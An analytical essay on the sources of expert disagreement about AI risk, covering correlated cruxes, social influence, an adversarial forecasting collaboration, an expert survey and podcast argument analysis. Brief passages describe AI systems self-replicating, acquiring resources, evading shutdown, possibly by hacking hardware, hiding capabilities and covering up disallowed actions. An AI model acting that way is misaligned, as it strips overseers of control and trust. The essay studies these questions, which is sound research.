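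That condition is plausible for whether AI will have dangerous goals, but doubtful for how soon AI will overtake people, where the gap depends on what one extrapolates. The invented figures used earlier for AI surpassing experts within five years were 50 per cent from theory, 70 per cent from AI trends and 5 per cent from historical base rates. The gap between theory and extrapolation is therefore −0.8 using AI trends and 2.9 using base rates. With the same spread of trust and noise as before, the correlation between this crux and one with a gap of 5 would be about −0.12 using AI trends and 0.36 using base rates. A researcher who doesn't decide in advance which extrapolation to use could fit the model to either result.

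The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what theory supports. If people's values of T_i instead vary independently on each crux, with a standard deviation of 2, and the average trust is 0.5, the correlation falls from 0.5 to about 0.32. Disagreements like the one between LeCun and Yudkowsky weaken the correlation but don't eliminate it. Even then, if answers to one crux correlate negatively with answers to two others, those two must correlate positively with each other, because only one weight varies.

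### Logical links between cruxes

Answers might also correlate because one is a reason for another. Someone may think that society has an 80 per cent chance of reacting too late if AI improves abruptly and a 30 per cent chance if it improves gradually. If their credence in an abrupt change rises from 20 to 70 per cent, their credence in a late reaction should rise from 40 to 65 per cent, whatever method they prefer. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of such dependencies in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, and the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) developed it into software that can handle probability estimates. If these links explain the clusters, the correlations should be strongest between cruxes that the diagrams connect, and persuading someone about one crux should also change their answers to the connected ones.

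Experiments on political opinion suggest that people make fewer adjustments of this kind than one might expect. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) had people read one of four newspaper articles, then asked for their opinions on the subjects of all four: rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and bank regulation. All the articles criticized wasteful or meddling government, so a reader persuaded by one had some reason to reconsider the other subjects. The articles clearly changed opinions on their own subjects, but only nine of 144 estimated effects on the other subjects were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The average effect on other subjects was −1.7 per cent of the direct effect, according to *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, which replaces a printed figure of 1.4 per cent. Neither figure differs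 reliably from zero.

One of the samples consisted of 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other professionals. Their opinions on different subjects correlated at 0.22 on average, but a change in one opinion did not spread to the others. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports a similar result for beliefs about income inequality and social mobility, even though some participants received an explicit cue that the two issues were connected.

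Logic probably matters more in the AI case, at least for that pair of cruxes, because an abrupt change in AI leaves society less time almost by definition, whereas these political opinions share only a loose principle. Some survey questions may also overlap in content, so that one answer implies another and the two correlate without a common cause. But Coppock and Green's results show that opinions can correlate among well-informed people without any of them being the reason for the others. Coppock and Green suspect that such people hold consistent sets of opinions partly because others rebuke them for inconsistency.

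### Social influence

In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) investigate why people who disagree about one subject tend to disagree about unrelated ones. In their simulations, agents repeatedly choose between an option that succeeds half the time and a less familiar one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. They try the option they currently favour, share their results and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. If they treat everyone's results alike, they always reach a consensus, though sometimes a false one.

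Weatherall and O'Connor then gave the agents several such problems at once and had them discount results from agents whose beliefs differed from their own. The population split into factions, and beliefs about unrelated problems became strongly correlated, even though all the agents reasoned in the same way and none had an ideology or anything to gain. AI researchers could form similar camps if those who expect AI soon mostly believe each other's evidence, and so pick up each other's views on alignment as well. The model shows only that factions can form without a common cause, and Weatherall and O'Connor don't deny that common causes sometimes produce them.

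Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, observed something like this in people. They divided American Democrats and Republicans among ten separate groups, or "worlds", and asked for their opinions on 20 unfamiliar issues. In eight worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far. In the two worlds without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. In the other eight, opinions on unrelated issues lined up by party, but the pattern varied between worlds. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more favourable in some worlds and Republicans in others. The correlations between issues in one world explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the same correlations in another.

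If trust in theory explains the clusters, which answers go together depends on what the theories imply, so the same clusters should appear even in research communities that have little contact with one another. Social influence, by contrast, allows each community to have its own bundle of answers. These bundles needn't be as arbitrary as those in the experiment, because Macy and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which people had few prior opinions, whereas AI researchers have heard arguments that favour some combinations over others.

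Social influence could also work through trust. A student might learn from a supervisor to dismiss thought experiments, which could then affect the student's answers to all six cruxes. Trust would be a common cause of those answers, and the supervisor's influence would explain the student's level of trust. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2025) combines individual and social influences on belief in a single theory and reports support for it from two surveys, so there is little reason to expect only one kind of influence.

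### Selection into professions

People choose where to work partly because of what they believe, and surveys of experts usually recruit by workplace. Suppose that in one field 80 per cent of people expect AI soon and 80 per cent expect it to have dangerous goals, while in another field both figures are 20 per cent. Suppose the two opinions are unrelated within each field. In a survey with equal numbers from both fields, the opinions will have a correlation of 0.36, all of which comes from mixing the fields.

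Within a single profession, selection can have the opposite effect. Imagine that half the population expects AI soon, half expects it to have dangerous goals, and the two opinions are unrelated. If the people who go into AI safety are exactly those with at least one of these opinions, every safety researcher who doesn't expect AI soon expects dangerous goals. Among safety researchers who do expect AI soon, only half expect dangerous goals. The two opinions therefore correlate at −0.5 within the profession. Statisticians call membership of the profession a collider because both opinions influence it.

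Researchers can check for mixing by looking at one profession at a time. If the clusters disappear within a profession, selection is a good explanation. But this check can also hide a real effect of trust. People who enjoy abstract argument may be more likely to enter AI safety, and comparing safety researchers only with each other would then remove much of the variation in trust. If the standard deviation of t within the profession were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the model's correlation would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

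### Choosing a method to suit a conclusion

People's conclusions might instead shape their views about method. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning have found many cases in which people judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. Kunda (1990) defined this motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) tested this with 36 people who expected to have children and believed that home care was better for a child than day care. Half planned to use day care anyway. All the participants read about two fictional studies, one that assigned children to a type of care at random and one that compared statistically matched groups. For some participants the randomized study favoured day care and the matched study favoured home care, and for the others the results were reversed. Those who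 planned to use day care rated a method more highly when its results favoured day care. Their belief that home care was better fell from 7.7 to 4.9 on a nine-point scale, while the belief of those who planned to use home care fell only from 7.9 to 7.2.

The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and none of the participants was an expert on research methods. Still, people could judge arguments about AI in a similar way. An engineer whose career depends on AI being safe has a motive to find theoretical arguments flimsy, and someone who has spent years warning about AI has the opposite motive. Even without such a motive, a person with good independent reasons to believe that AI is safe might reasonably think less of a theory that predicts disaster.

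If people choose methods to suit their conclusions, the same person should praise theory on subjects where they like its results and dismiss it where they don't. Researchers could therefore measure trust on subjects where participants have no stake, ideally before they have formed views about AI. This measure should predict participants' answers about AI if trust helps cause those answers, but not if participants decide what to trust after reaching them.

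The table sets out what each explanation, acting alone, would lead us to expect.

| | Correlation among people with equal trust in theory | Correlation within one profession | Effect of persuading someone about one crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in theory | None | Remains, but may be weaker | Other answers stay the same |
| Logical links | Remains between connected cruxes | Remains | Connected answers change |
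| Social influence | Remains unless factions also share a method | Remains if the profession has factions | Other answers may change slowly as the person listens to different people |
| Selection | Remains in mixed samples | Disappears or turns negative | Other answers stay the same |
| Method chosen to suit a conclusion | May disappear | Remains | Stated trust changes |

### Imperfect measures of trust

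The table's first column describes people with exactly equal trust, whom no questionnaire can identify. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on 120 summer days. Ice cream sales correlate with swimming pool deaths at 0.49 because hot weather increases both. Holding the recorded temperature fixed removes the correlation, but holding people's ratings of how hot it felt fixed reduces it only to 0.33. A careless analyst with only those ratings would conclude that ice cream sales help to predict drownings even after allowing for the heat.

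A measure of trust in theory would suffer from the same defect. Its reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences in trust, with the rest being error. In the model above, two answers correlate at 0.5 entirely because of trust. If the measure has a reliability of 0.6, its squared correlation with each answer is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The correlation between the answers that is left after holding the measure fixed is

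(0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.29

Trust explains all of the original correlation, yet more than half of it seems to remain after adjusting for a noisy measure of trust. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula for a common cause measured with error and shows that the remaining correlation shrinks steadily as the measure improves. At a reliability of 0.8, it would be 0.17. Sorting people into two camps, such as Steinhardt's Engineering and Philosophy, isn't much better than using the noisy measure. Even if trust were measured without error, normally distributed and split at the median, a correlation of about 0.27 would remain within each camp.

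With a larger sample, researchers would measure the leftover correlation more precisely, so they would be more likely to conclude, wrongly, that something besides trust must be at work. They would do better to estimate the reliability of their trust measure and compare the leftover correlation with the value that this reliability predicts, 0.29 in this case, instead of with zero. They could also make the opposite error. If the questionnaire asks whether arguments about superintelligence are convincing, it partly measures opinions about AI, and controlling for it could remove correlations that trust didn't cause.

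### Counting correlated answers

All this affects how much a reader should learn from an expert who gives the alarming answer to five cruxes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When n answers are equally accurate and the errors in every pair correlate at r, the equivalent number is

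n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

If the expert's five answers are correlated at 0.5 because of shared error, they carry about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent answers. Suppose each answer alone would justify doubling the odds that the overall situation is alarming. Five independent answers would multiply the odds by 32, raising a probability of 50 per cent to 97 per cent. With normally distributed errors, the five correlated answers would multiply the odds by only about 3.2, raising the same probability to 76 per cent.

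The discount applies equally to a sceptic's five reassuring answers. It does not apply if the expert gives theory the weight it deserves, because the answers would then share a correct judgement about method.

Asking the same expert about more cruxes adds little information. Ten answers from one expert are worth 1.8 independent answers, and no number of them can be worth more than two. Five answers from each of two experts are worth 3.3 if the experts' trust in theory is unrelated, but less if both learned how to weigh theory from the same teacher.

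## What worried and sceptical forecasters learned from eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to work out why they disagreed. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A shorter version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

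They concluded that the disagreement went beyond AI. The worried participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. This is very close to a difference in trust in theory, although the details don't fit that description exactly.

### The participants and their forecasts

The organisers chose 11 sceptics from their 2022 forecasting tournament. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters (generalists selected for an accurate record on short-term questions) and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers looked for people likely to put the risk above 10 per cent, starting with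 names supplied by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The participants argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's position. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

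Argument doesn't seem to have caused most of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

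Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate well either. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. This weighs against the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew the arguments, though a person can summarize an argument without thinking it through. Stubbornness may also be common in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, while 24 per cent said they had not and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

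### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

The question that did the most to bring members of the two groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade attempts to shut them down "in the wild". METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, was then called ARC Evals.

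A concerned participant with the alias Yael put the chance of a yes at 31.5 per cent and the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 per cent. A yes would raise Yael's estimate of the risk to 30.5 per cent, and a no would lower it to 19.4 per cent. The value of information is the average size of this change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

value of information = p(yes) × D(30.5%, 22.9%) + p(no) × D(19.4%, 22.9%)

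Here D is q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a standard measure of the distance between a new probability q and an old one p. With natural logarithms the two distances are 0.0153 and 0.0036, so the value is 0.315 × 0.0153 + 0.685 × 0.0036, or about 0.0073. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.538 to Yael, so the answer to this question is worth about 1.4 per cent as much as perfect knowledge.

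The value of discrimination measures how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.20 per cent and the chance of a yes at 15 per cent. Blake's estimate of the risk would be 0.22 per cent after a yes and just under 0.20 after a no. Yael and Blake now differ by 22.7 percentage points, and this gap would grow to 30.3 points after a yes and shrink to 19.2 after a no. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's two estimates into a 22 per cent chance of a yes, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. They measure disagreement with D instead of percentage points, and on that scale the expected reduction is 5.35 per cent.

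This was the typical result for the study's best question. Of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the answer would bring 49 closer together than the answer to any other question would. This is mainly because the concerned participants would worry less if evaluators found nothing. The sceptics' expectation of becoming alarmed would contribute much less. Consistency also limits the chance sceptics can give to a large rise in their own estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.10 per cent can't coherently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance of soon putting it above 1 per cent.

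### Theory and demonstrations

The questions most relevant to method appear below, with each group's median forecasts. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group put the risk at 25 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.10 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
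| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| A capable language model provably never describes violence | 10% | 5% | 8% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

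An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would almost remove the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as an example of the concerned group's greater trust in theory. The sceptics' low starting point doesn't fully explain the contrast, because the concerned group's odds of catastrophe would fall by a factor of about 16, and a sceptic could match that drop by going from 0.10 to 0.006 per cent.

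But the question mixes trust in theory with trust in people. The concerned group would choose the panel that decided whether the solution worked, so a sceptic who distrusted the panel would learn little from its verdict. Forecasters also spent just ten minutes on the question, and someone already at 0.10 per cent may not have bothered to work out a smaller number.

The question about violence gives some support to the explanation based on trust in theory. It required developers to show, through both testing and "robust theoretical reasoning", that no input could make the model describe violence. Several concerned participants said that meeting this requirement would reassure them because it would mean researchers understood language models far better.

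Evidence of dangerous autonomous abilities would have nearly the opposite effect. The sceptics' median would rise tenfold, while the concerned group's would stay at 25 per cent. Gus, a sceptic who would go from 0.5 to 5 per cent, said that such a finding would mean people were building systems that are difficult to control. Kim would go from 0.02 to 5 per cent. A demonstration could persuade these sceptics. However, the tenfold rise is in the group's median forecast. The median change for an individual sceptic was smaller, from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent.

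The concerned group's median stays steady, but some members would change their estimates greatly, in both directions. Five would raise theirs by between 5 and 20 percentage points. Ume would cut theirs from 60 to 3 per cent, reasoning that a misaligned system clever enough to do these things would either take over or hide its abilities, so an AI that openly displayed them in a test would probably be aligned. Ume's theory of how a clever agent behaves makes an otherwise alarming observation reassuring, so even a clear demonstration may not bring the estimates of people with different theories closer together.

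The question about autonomous abilities doesn't close until the end of 2030. By late 2026, some of what it describes seems closer than it did in 2023. AI systems can finish week-long software tasks and, as Lindsey reported, have sometimes tried to cover up disallowed actions. That isn't enough for a yes, which would require an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, either in real conditions or in tests that closely imitate them. Two concerned participants expected evading shutdown to be the hardest. One of them, Zoe, pointed out that copies running on cloud computers leave logs that people can trace, so the AI would have to find other hardware, perhaps by hacking into it.

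### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. For the concerned group, these were the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If at least three of them halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned median would fall from 25 to 6 per cent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their forecasts at all. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their reasons for changing their minds might not persuade him.

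The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became worried. The concerned group would also learn from this, but only about a fifth as much as from whether alignment researchers changed their minds (0.43 against 2.43 per cent of the maximum). The question about alignment researchers would also widen the disagreement more than any other. Most participants expected these researchers not to change their minds, in which case the concerned group would become more worried and the sceptics would not change their views.

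Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply planning to follow their friends. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. The answers don't distinguish between two explanations. Participants may differ in how much they trust theory, and so trust experts who weigh arguments as they do. Or they may belong to factions like those in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, which form without any difference in method.

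### Default success and default failure

Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the two groups were multiplying different probabilities. The sceptics tended to list the events that must all happen for humanity to go extinct. With four such events at 50 per cent each, the chance of extinction is about 6 per cent, as in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of four safeguards. Teshi called this reasoning "default-success".

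The concerned group tended to list the things that must all happen for humanity to survive, an approach Teshi called default-failure. If there are three of them, again at 50 per cent each, the chance of survival is 12.5 per cent and the chance of extinction is 87.5 per cent.

In this example both sides multiply correctly, and neither is more confident about any step. They differ about the futures that their lists leave out. Someone who reasons by default-success assumes that humanity survives in all of those futures, while someone who reasons by default-failure assumes that it survives in none of them. The choice between these assumptions depends heavily on whether AI will have dangerous goals unless somebody prevents it. If it will, survival requires somebody to succeed at something difficult, whereas otherwise extinction requires a series of accidents.

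Three sceptics named the number of steps to extinction as their main disagreement with the other group. This could mean either of two objections. One is that an outcome is improbable if many things must all go wrong to produce it. The other is that a long argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, so its conclusion deserves little weight. Only the second expresses distrust of theory. The first relies on a theory about which steps a catastrophe would need, because nobody has observed one. Some sceptics made both objections. Flint stressed the "complex causal chain of events" that extinction would require, while Blake thought that reality usually overwhelms theory "unless the theory is well grounded in math or something".

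In the final survey, Yael listed "Extinction looks conjunctive" among the sceptics' best arguments and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" among the concerned group's, where "conjunctive" means that several things must all happen. The sceptics may have absorbed the second argument less well, in which case the groups understood each other less completely than the survey suggests. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the need for many things to go right came first in the concerned group's account of its own case but was missing from the sceptics' account of that case.

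### Which claim is extraordinary

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that AI will kill everyone, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

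The second view also has historical support. The arrival of humans often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents and perhaps other human species. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9 to 17.5 per cent after finding that this record was less bleak than they had believed. Someone who relies on reference classes should respond this way, yet this participant belonged to the group that supposedly prefers theory.

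Other concerned participants did want to set reference classes aside. Wesley told Blake in a call that reference classes are less useful for forecasting AI than for most other forecasts, and preferred to argue about the details of the case.

Past frequencies can't determine whether AI belongs with new technologies or with new species. The concerned group's comparison to a new species assumes that AI will act on goals of its own, which is one of the things in dispute. The sceptics' comparison to technologies such as electricity depends just as much on the assumption that it won't.

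### Trend lines and slow change

The concerned participants cited trends in AI more than the sceptics did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the concerned group trusted theory and the sceptics trusted extrapolation. Xander observed that language models had become useful for writing and programming as they got better at predicting text, and expected this to continue. Pascal thought that extrapolating the growth of computing power "leads to very dramatic conclusions". When the concerned participants summarized the case against their own view, Xander included a general scepticism about extending trend lines.

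The sceptics relied more on how slowly the world usually changes. Ash argued that a technology that will be widely available by 2030 should already have a consumer market, and saw none for robots that can do human tasks. Blake recalled earlier alarms about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. Others expected a long tail of tasks that AI would still fail at, as had happened with self-driving cars. If we score trust in theory, AI trends and historical base rates separately, these sceptics seem to have low trust in untested theory and high trust in base rates. They did not put much weight on the recent progress of deep learning.

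Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2 per cent. Every sceptic's estimate of that chance was lower than the lowest in the concerned group.

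The two groups' forecasts are closer over a thousand years. The concerned group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics placed most of this risk after 2100, so part of the original disagreement is about how soon such outcomes might happen.

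Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain the whole disagreement. The median concerned participant gave a 12 per cent chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave about 0.02 per cent, although both expected such AI to exist by then. This several-hundredfold difference reflects disagreement about what goals AI will have and whether people can stop it.

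The sceptics had their own theories about what goals AI will have. Eve argued that engineers don't give machines unlimited goals. A real paperclip machine would be built to make plenty of paperclips in a limited time at a limited cost, with rewards that level off, so a plan to seize the planet would score worse than an ordinary one. Wesley replied that Turner's extension of the power-seeking theorems also covers agents with limited goals. Eve answered that this sort of power-seeking means taking shortcuts that make a system perform badly, and doesn't threaten humanity's existence. Both sides argued almost entirely from theory, and their disagreement depended on the bridging premise about idealized agents.

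Kim, Xander and Dean also combined theories about bottlenecks with facts about the present when they debated how fast AI could improve itself. Kim argued from past technologies: books made it easier to write books, and trucks carried truck parts, but neither caused explosive growth. Xander relied on economic models in which the number of researchers limits progress, and supported them with the price of running GPT-4. Dean, a sceptic, replied that chip factories and data centres take years to build.

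### What the study could not separate

Twenty-two people are too few to establish much about researchers or forecasters in general. The organisers also recruited them for the opposing views that the study was meant to explain. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group came largely through Open Philanthropy's contacts and the wider effective altruism movement. The two groups therefore differed in profession, friends and method as well as in their views. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers would need reasonable numbers of worried superforecasters and sceptical safety researchers.

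The organisers did not measure participants' trust in theory, but inferred that the groups differed in it from what they wrote and said about AI. One reader objected that it is premature to call this a difference in worldview, because the concerned participants might rely on long arguments only for AI. Another suggested that their position forces them to use such arguments. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide, whereas someone who expects continuity can point to the record. If this is right, being worried about AI causes people to use theory, and the hypothesis has the causation backwards.

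The forecasts about cruxes were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37 per cent after ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent after an hour. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but some then lowered their forecasts because of political attention to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants to test how much the question rankings depended on chance, and only a few of the top questions reliably kept their rank.

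The participants' answers can't show whether the cruxes are independent of one another once trust in theory is accounted for, because the organisers didn't ask how the cruxes were correlated or what people would believe if several events happened together. The wording of the questions may also have hidden some agreement. When asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a sceptic may picture a technicality in a laboratory, while a worried person pictures a system defying a government. They would then give different answers even if they would react identically to the same event.

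Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why the groups prefer different kinds of reasoning. They suggest some combination of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality, social incentives and other factors. They noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, which might indicate greater conscientiousness. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these ideas for future research, along with whether the difference in trust would persist in debates about other subjects.

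## What surveys, transcripts and a study of philosophers show

A survey of AI experts, an analysis of podcast interviews, and several attempts to find general tendencies behind philosophers' opinions also bear on the hypothesis that trust in theory drives people's views of AI risk. None of them measured trust in theory, so none can show whether opinions on different cruxes would still be correlated among people who trust theory equally. But they show which opinions and arguments go together, and some of the patterns fit poorly with a simple contrast between theorists and empiricists.

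### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 experts who took part rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about AI.

Experts who thought people overstate catastrophic risks from AI also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, combines the beliefs that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

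The clusters are looser than these names suggest. Field built them from the statements with the strongest correlations, and treated a correlation of 0.25 as enough to link two statements. About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is a coherent position but belongs to neither cluster.

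The response rate of about 10 per cent adds to the uncertainty. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply, which would exaggerate concern. If committed sceptics were also more likely to reply than people with mixed views, the clusters would look tighter in the survey than they are in the profession.

Field also asked how well respondents knew various concepts. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. With around 100 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to just below zero.

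In the paper's abstract, Field writes that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The results section must be right, because Field also reports that 63 per cent had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it, which leaves 37 per cent who knew at least a little about it.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. A few safety researchers might also account for most of the correlation, because they both know the vocabulary and worry about the risk. Their average scores in the survey are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were about seven of them. If these seven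 averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1.1, the correlation across the whole sample would be nearly −0.2, even if familiarity had nothing to do with concern among the others.

In a small experiment within the survey, each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. The texts included an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, and each text had only about 20 readers because just 87 people got past this stage. The sceptics in the eight-week forecasting debate studied the subject for far longer, and they hardly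 changed their estimates either.

### Sceptics who distrust trend lines

Field sees a resemblance between the two clusters and Steinhardt's Engineering and Philosophy, but one survey result seems to conflict with it. Safety researchers agreed much more than academics that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. If the resemblance held, we would expect the people closest to ordinary machine learning to rely most on extrapolation from existing systems.

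If the seven safety researchers' answers vary about as much as everyone else's, the gap between them and the academics is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't just chance. The gap may not hold for safety researchers in general, though, because most of the seven had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship and could have learned this opinion from one another.

People who think existing methods will reach AGI are extrapolating far beyond machine learning's record. Some who disagree rely on theory instead. One respondent wrote that neural techniques could never produce AGI, a claim that cannot be extrapolated from past results.

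A few respondents rejected extrapolation outright. When asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one complained about people who "extrapolate naively from a graph" and said nobody can use trends to predict the future. This respondent pointed out that if Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, continued forever, transistors would eventually be smaller than the smallest length physicists consider meaningful. That is a fair objection, though a theoretical one. Another respondent compared the text's reasoning to Kurzweil's forecasts. Field printed only a selection of these comments, so we can't tell how common the attitude was.

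The professions also disagreed little about the statement closest to instrumental convergence, that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35. They differed far more about whether we can always turn AIs off (1.29 against 2.93) and whether AGI is too far away to worry about (1.86 against 3.18). If the two groups differed mainly in how much they trust theoretical arguments about agents, we would expect a larger gap on the first statement, which is the conclusion of the best-known such argument. However, most academics barely knew the argument, so they might have accepted its conclusion for some other reason.

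### Arguments on a podcast

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong studied how people argue in public. The September 2026 version of their paper, *Why They Disagree*, covers almost every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and a third checked the summaries against the transcript and combined them. The three models then followed the same procedure to break each guest's case into conclusions and supporting premises.

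The models labelled every premise as factual, predictive, causal, definitional or evaluative (a judgement about what is good or bad). They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most of which rested on four to seven premises. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the models' later judgements about where two guests disagree.

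For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and had the models find the premises on which each pair disagreed. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain even if the pair's other disagreements were settled. The table compares how often each type of premise occurred with how often it was the root of a disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
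|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

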